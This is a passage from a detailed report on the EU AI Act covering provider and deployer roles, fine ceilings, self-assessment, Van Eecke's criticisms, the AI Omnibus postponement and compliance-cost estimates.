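Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose. The bank would also become the provider of the CV tool if it put its own name on the tool or modified it substantially. Cooley's post on scope, which Van Eecke co-signed, does not mention that a company's role can change after the purchase.

An employer that used a general writing assistant to rank applicants would take on all of a provider's duties, from risk management to registration, even though it did not develop the software. Under the amendment, the original provider must give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into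 a high-risk one. Suppliers of general AI tools have good reason to say this in their terms. An employer that ignored such a term would have a provider's duties without the information to fulfil them, so it should check the terms before using a tool this way.

### Fines

Van Eecke's slides give only the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which applies to prohibited practices. Most breaches of the high-risk duties, whether by providers or deployers, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. Cooley's July 2024 post, co-signed by Van Eecke, gives a range that starts at €7.5 million or 1.5%. The news agency Agence Europe also reported 1.5% for the December 2023 deal, but the figure in the Act as adopted is 1%.

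For large companies, the higher of the two amounts is the ceiling. For SMEs, it is the lower one.

| Breach | Ceiling in the Act | Large company, €2 billion turnover | SME, €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
| Most high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

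A large company that used the headline figure to plan for its CV tool would overestimate its exposure by more than half. All these amounts are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company did to limit the harm.

Van Eecke and Eastwood reported that the proposal would cap penalties for small mid-caps, but the final law gives these companies the lower amount only in the second and third rows of the table. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million could pay at most €3.6 million for breaching a high-risk duty, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice. An SME at the €50 million turnover limit could pay at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice.

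Article 99, which sets these ceilings, does not list the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so national law mostly determines the penalties for skipping one. The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make it comply. For the company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is about €274,000 a day.

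### Does self-assessment leave too much to providers?

A book chapter by legal scholars, *The European Union's AI Act*, finds "good reasons for skepticism" about whether the Act's regulatory structure will protect people effectively. Self-assessment is plausibly one of them. The company that makes the CV tool wants to sell it, but also chooses the tests, decides which remaining risks are acceptable and declares that the product complies, and no one outside the company needs to read the file first.

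Harmonised standards are supposed to limit this freedom. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, while one that does not must justify its own methods. This works better for questions such as how to document a test or protect a server than for fundamental rights. A standard can require a provider to measure the difference in selection rates between men and women, but deciding how large a difference is acceptable is a legal and political question, and European standards bodies are private organisations in which industry is well represented.

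Defenders of this approach can also point to enforcement after the sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand an AI system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking are not enough. They can have the system withdrawn and fine its provider, and individuals can complain to them. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documentation, but since the amendment they have to request it from the market surveillance authority. Requiring an outside assessment for every recruitment or education tool would also need far more notified bodies, and the European Union's legislators already cited delays in setting up the conformity assessment system as a reason for amending the Act.

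These checks are better at catching poor documentation than harm that nobody has noticed. An applicant whom the CV tool ranks 300th does not know how it ranked similar people, and so has little basis for a complaint. Much will depend on whether authorities inspect systems without waiting for complaints, and they have no track record yet. If self-assessment works badly, Article 43 allows the Commission to require outside assessment in the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

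## Where he finds the Act unclear or burdensome, and what others answer

Van Eecke's public criticisms of the AI Act consist of four short press comments made between July 2025 and August 2026. All four are about the Act's design and timing rather than any particular duty, such as logging or human oversight. He made the first three while the EU was still debating whether to postpone the high-risk rules.

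### His criticisms, from July 2025 to August 2026

In July 2025, the heads of 44 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years because they found its rules unclear and overlapping. The Financial Times quoted Van Eecke in its report on their letter, but other outlets' versions of the quote differ. In Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU's AI Act* (2025), he speaks of "a classic example of regulitis" that overlooks what industry needs most, "legal certainty". CryptoRank has the same wording, but SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) has "regulation" and "certainty" instead. "Regulitis", which makes regulation sound like an illness, is probably the original, since an editor is more likely to replace an odd word than to invent one.

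He may have been describing the Act's timetable and not the whole law, since SiliconANGLE and CryptoRank both place the quote soon after a passage on the Act's staggered start. The Commission was also late with a code of practice for general-purpose models, which it had promised for May, although the rules for those models would start in August. None of these reports quotes him asking for a pause, and he does not appear to have called for one since.

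That November, the Financial Times ran a critical article about the Act. The newspaper, not Van Eecke, chose the word "botched" in the headline. According to Cooley's summary, Van Eecke argues that AI is a process that keeps changing and that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat it as a product. This is his most substantial criticism, because more time would not fix it.

In December, after the Commission had proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, he told Politico that any compliance work companies did now could be wasted if the rules changed, according to Cooley. Many companies were freezing such work. His written advice in Law360 that month was less discouraging. He and Eastwood told companies to follow the standards' progress and keep evidence of how they had classified their systems. The warning and the advice are compatible, because a company that built its tests around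 a draft standard might have to redo them, but a list of its AI systems would be useful under any timetable.

Van Eecke called the Act "a messy piece of legislation" in an interview with Axios in August 2026, just after the disclosure duties began to apply. Axios did not report which parts he found messy. Amy Worley of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group was more favourable in the same article, saying that the technology is moving fast and companies need a standard, which the Act at least gives them. Van Eecke was neutral in a comment to the Financial Times that month. According to Cooley's *AI's 'Cookie Banner' Moment*, he said the Act had largely felt abstract until then, but consumers would now begin to see labels on AI-generated content.

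### How the AI Omnibus came about

The official reason for the postponement was that the harmonised standards were late. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, the Commission set a deadline of April 2025, then moved it to the end of August, and by November the bodies had still not published the standards. About 35 were in preparation. A finished standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and published it in the Official Journal, which can take several months. Companies estimated that they would then need at least a year to comply with a single standard, but the original timetable would have left them a few months at most.

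Political pressure was growing too. In June 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, wanted a pause until the law's drawbacks were better understood, according to a January post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026). Fortune (2025) cited a Financial Times report that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the Act.

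Critics see the Omnibus as a product of lobbying. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites a count by two campaign groups, in which business groups accounted for 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 and NGOs for 16%. The count shows that business groups had more access, but the standards are late regardless of who lobbied.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, but the old deadline of 2 August 2026 remained law for the next eight months. Van Eecke and Eastwood saw a risk in this because the Commission had put the postponement in the same bill as all its other amendments, instead of proposing a separate "stop-the-clock" law. If the Parliament and the member states failed to agree on the whole package in time, the high-risk rules would start without the standards. In that case, they expected uneven enforcement and possible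 lawsuits, and thought that a retroactive fix would face tight legal limits. The legislators adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, just in time to replace the old deadline.

Several of the changes that the two lawyers had described became law in a different form:

| Proposal of November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|
| High-risk rules start after the Commission finds standards or other support adequate, or on fixed final dates | Fixed dates only |
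| No registration for Annex III systems that qualify for the exemption | Registration stays, in a simpler form |
| All providers and deployers may use sensitive data to correct bias | Adopted, but only where strictly necessary |
| Older generative systems have until 2 February 2027 to mark their output | 2 December 2026 |
| No compulsory template for monitoring after sale | Adopted |
| An EU-level sandbox, where companies test systems under a regulator's guidance | Adopted; national sandboxes get an extra year, until August 2027 |
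| The AI Office alone supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models | Adopted where one company or group makes both, with exceptions such as policing and banking |

The legislators also added the two bans on sexual material, which the Commission had not proposed. Many businesses were still dissatisfied. In July 2026, companies and trade bodies told Politico that the EU's wider simplification drive was too slow and too complicated, according to The Next Web's *Europe torched its own rulebook to please business*.

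### Does a product-safety law suit AI that keeps changing?

Van Eecke is right about the Act's origins. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe Europe's product safety regime as the core of the Act's structure. The Commission modelled the Act on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that this benefits regulators, who can rely on established rules and practices. The scheme works well for products such as toasters, whose makers test one design and sell thousands of identical units.

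AI software is less stable. The maker of a CV-screening tool might retrain it every month on new applications, while another company updates the language model underneath it. Customers may also use the tool in ways the maker never planned. An interviewee from Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklift trucks, told Hacker and colleagues that this was "a chicken-and-egg problem" because the provider cannot give the deployer all the necessary information without knowing what the deployer will do with the system. A check before sale can miss much of the risk in such cases.

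But the provider must still manage risks and monitor the system after selling it, and the system needs a new assessment after a substantial change. The Act also requires a quality management system, which governs how the company works and is therefore close to regulating a process. Van Eecke's criticism thus fits the Act's legal framework better than it fits the duties.

Changes in the technology do not always make the rules out of date. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), policy researcher Risto Uuk answers a related criticism, often made, that ChatGPT caught the EU's negotiators by surprise and proved that regulators are always behind. Uuk finds this account incomplete because the Commission's proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risks, not the technology itself. Ranking job applicants can be unfair whether the software is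 a simple statistical model or a chatbot. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which have no single use, and legislators had to write separate rules for them.

The objection is strongest on what counts as a substantial change. The provider judges this first and has an interest in calling an update minor. Twenty small updates could turn the CV tool into a different system without any one of them requiring a new assessment. The exception for a learning system's planned changes helps only with changes the provider can foresee.

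Fixing this would probably make the law longer, because rules that follow a system through all its changes need more provisions on updates, monitoring and shared responsibility. That conflicts with Van Eecke's complaint that the law is already messy. The Dutch legal scholars Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024) found in *De Europese AI-verordening* that the Act became more and more complex as legislators responded to criticism, including criticism about the special nature of AI as a "product".

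Some companies want the opposite of what he seems to want. One European AI company told Hacker and colleagues that the basic mistake was "trying to regulate technology rather than products". The company argued that if the law covered only products, it would always be clear that the seller was responsible. Van Eecke has not publicly described what a process-based AI law would look like. Data protection law, his other main field, could be a model because it regulates how organisations handle data rather than what they sell, but companies have long complained that it is vague too.

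### Did postponement give companies certainty?

Supporters of a delay argued that without standards, a company could not know what evidence would satisfy an authority and would have to pay for expert opinions instead. Large firms can afford these more easily than small ones. Hacker and colleagues thought the industry's demand for a postponement was justified for this reason. One option they suggested was to start the rules in August 2027 and enforce them a year later. *Should the EU pause its AI Act*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, adds that more time could allow regulators to give clearer guidance.

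Opponents of a delay included people who knew the standards problem well. In *Don't abandon our values*, Kai Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben urged the EU to keep to its plan. Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament on digital policy, and Hallensleben has chaired the European committee that drafts the AI standards. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that authorities would be short of staff and lenient at first anyway, so companies acting in good faith had little to fear from the original date. A formal delay, he argued, would mainly prevent authorities from pursuing deliberate and very serious violations. He also feared the same discussion would happen again a year later.

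The proposal increased uncertainty in the short term. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that the proposal was slowing investment in compliance and unsettling people who work in AI governance. Some governments were considering retroactive fixes. This supports what Van Eecke told Politico a month earlier.

The final law removed the uncertainty about whether the rules would start early, which had depended on a vague test of whether support was "adequate". But the rules will now start on fixed dates, and the standards may not be ready by then. According to a September 2026 post on Verfassungsblog, CEN and CENELEC were still working on them, and a standard that works in one sector may be close to meaningless in another. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, notes that few bodies are yet qualified to carry out outside assessments.

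Van Eecke and Regenhardt advise companies to keep preparing during the extra time. "Do not stand down on compliance planning," they wrote in a July 2026 post for Cooley. Experts also told Bertuzzi that companies that move early gain an advantage. Cooley sells help with such planning, but Maria Zerhusen, who does not share that interest, also found early preparation manageable. She is head of research at Empion, a company that makes recruitment software, and told Hacker and colleagues that her firm had started early and that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". She also complained that firms that take the law seriously are at a disadvantage as long as nobody stops others from ignoring it. Preparation is mostly a cost until customers ask for proof or authorities start checking, when it is likely to pay off.

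The delay may also let some systems stay outside the Act, a problem that preparation will not solve. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely", unless its provider substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to sell the riskiest systems early, because they are subject to the most obligations. Van Eecke and Eastwood had treated the same incentive as a matter of business strategy.

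The two lawyers observed that the Act is more lenient toward older models than ordinary product law is. EU rules for electronics, for example, generally apply to each unit when it is sold, even if the design is old. The AI Act's exemption for older models also covers deployers, so a bank that used an old CV tool would not have the high-risk duties either. The bans and other laws would still apply.

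Van Eecke emphasises that AI systems change, and the size of the gap depends on how much they do. A provider that wants to keep the exemption cannot significantly change the system's design, but few software companies leave a product alone for years. Those that do leave it alone may be selling outdated tools. The greater danger is that providers will describe major redesigns as routine updates and authorities will lack the records to prove otherwise.

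### How heavy is the burden?

Van Eecke has not put a figure on the cost of compliance. The fullest account of what companies expect is the study by Hacker and colleagues for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In September and October 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose companies of different sizes, from sectors such as banking, healthcare and carmaking, and also spoke to civil society organisations. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

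Most interviewees supported the Act's aims and its risk-based approach. SAP, the German software company, preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The companies complained mainly about duplication. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. A manager at Tiplu, which makes medical software, saw human oversight as the only really new requirement. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief from October 2025, likewise concludes that companies struggle most with overlapping EU laws rather than with the Act itself.

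Smaller companies said their burden was heavier. The head of Zana Technologies, a health technology firm, said a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer on the same day as its chief technology officer. Some firms avoided high-risk products, and others deliberately put off compliance until there were authorities to enforce it.

These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems companies face, but not of how common the problems are or what they cost. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so interviewees were describing what they expected. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have brought in more firms with complaints. Some of the fear also seems exaggerated. Zerhusen described the Act as about a thousand pages long, but the official English text has 144 pages.

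Cost estimates differ widely. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the European Commission expected a provider to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. It expected deployers to spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Technology Industries of Finland, a trade association, estimates that introducing AI into a product costs €320,000 to €600,000 upfront, plus running costs.

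The estimates probably differ largely because each side counts different costs. A study that the Commission ordered for its proposal estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A medical device maker already has such a system and would only need to adapt it, but a start-up with one product would have to pay for all of it, which could cost more than the product is worth. The Commission's low figure is thus realistic mainly for established manufacturers, and the Finnish one for newcomers. The 2026 amendment lets independent SMEs simplify parts of their quality management, which should lower the cost for some of them, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

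In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology firms reported delays due to regulation, and fewer than a third felt confident about complying with new rules, according to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025). The Act's high-risk duties cannot have caused those delays because they were not yet in force, so the survey does not settle whether the duties are burdensome.

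Civil society groups object to counting only the costs to companies. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, asked Hacker and colleagues what kind of innovation the Act supposedly holds back and whom that innovation would serve. Hacker and colleagues want simpler rules and public money for small firms, but they reject a general exemption for these firms. They point out that a badly designed hiring tool is just as discriminatory when its provider has fewer than 250 employees.
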